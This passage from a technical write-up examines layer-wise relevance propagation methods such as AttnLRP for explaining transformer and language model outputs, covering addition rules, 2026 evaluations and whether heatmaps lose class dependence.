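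Propagating relevance through single operations makes the explanation depend more on how the program is written. For addition, Lee and Millan Arias propose sharing relevance in proportion to absolute size. Under this rule, the final 1 in 5 − 4 + 1 = 2 receives a relevance of 1 if the program adds the first two terms first, but 0.15 if it adds the last two first. LRP-0 gives it 1 in both cases. The proposed rule also gives the −4 positive relevance, a defect that Bach and colleagues had pointed out in 2015.

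### Tests from 2026

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, applied AttnLRP to real mistakes by Qwen3 and Olmo-3 language models in mathematics, coding, instruction following and agent tasks. For each mistake, they looked for the first wrong token and an alternative that would have corrected the response, then explained the difference between the two tokens' logits. Only about 200 of the 926 failures could be traced to a single token with a clear alternative, and the heatmaps were informative for only some of these.

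*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compares methods for ranking a language model's internal parts. For whole attention heads and feedforward layers, AttnLRP scored slightly below integrated gradients on every task. On addition, for example, AttnLRP scored 1.19, integrated gradients 1.20, and gradient times input 0.14. In another comparison, AttnLRP beat integrated gradients on all eight tasks with results for both. The better method therefore depends on the kind of component as well as the model.

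The choice between attention rules may matter little in some transformers. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026), which studies networks trained on gene activity, reports that LRP outperformed integrated gradients, gradient times input and attention rollout in removal tests. Replacing AttnLRP with the constant-attention rule in one part of a model barely changed the ranking of genes, with correlations of 0.999 for relevance within the same cell and 0.946 across all cells.

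### Does the rank-1 collapse carry over?

Z-plus heatmaps lose their dependence on the class because the rule multiplies many matrices without negative entries. Attention weights are never negative either, so transformers might seem to have the same problem. The theorem best fits attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices directly. But rollout already cannot distinguish between classes, because it never uses the output being explained.

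The convergence argument does not fit CP-LRP or AttnLRP in language models. The relevance shares that an attention head passes down depend on the token vectors as well as the weights, and those vectors have negative entries. The linear layers use the epsilon rule, which keeps negative contributions, and AttnLRP's softmax rule can also reverse signs. These methods are closest to LRP-0, which did not converge in the image classifiers that Sixt and colleagues tested. Convergence is therefore unlikely in language models, but this is inferred from the form of the rules rather than measured, and LRP-α2β1 converged despite also having negative entries.

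The verb benchmark offers some indirect support. Each of its heatmaps explains the difference between two logits. Because the backward pass is linear in the relevance it starts from, this heatmap equals the heatmap for one verb form minus the heatmap for the other. On Llama, AttnLRP's difference usually pointed to the subject, so the two heatmaps were not identical. But contrastive LRP also produced useful differences from z-plus heatmaps that looked the same, so a small difference between the two heatmaps could be enough to produce this result.

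Image transformers are a more doubtful case because AttnLRP uses the gamma rule in their linear layers, and a large γ weakens the negative contributions that separate the classes. Running Sixt and colleagues' cosine test on both kinds of model could resolve this doubt.
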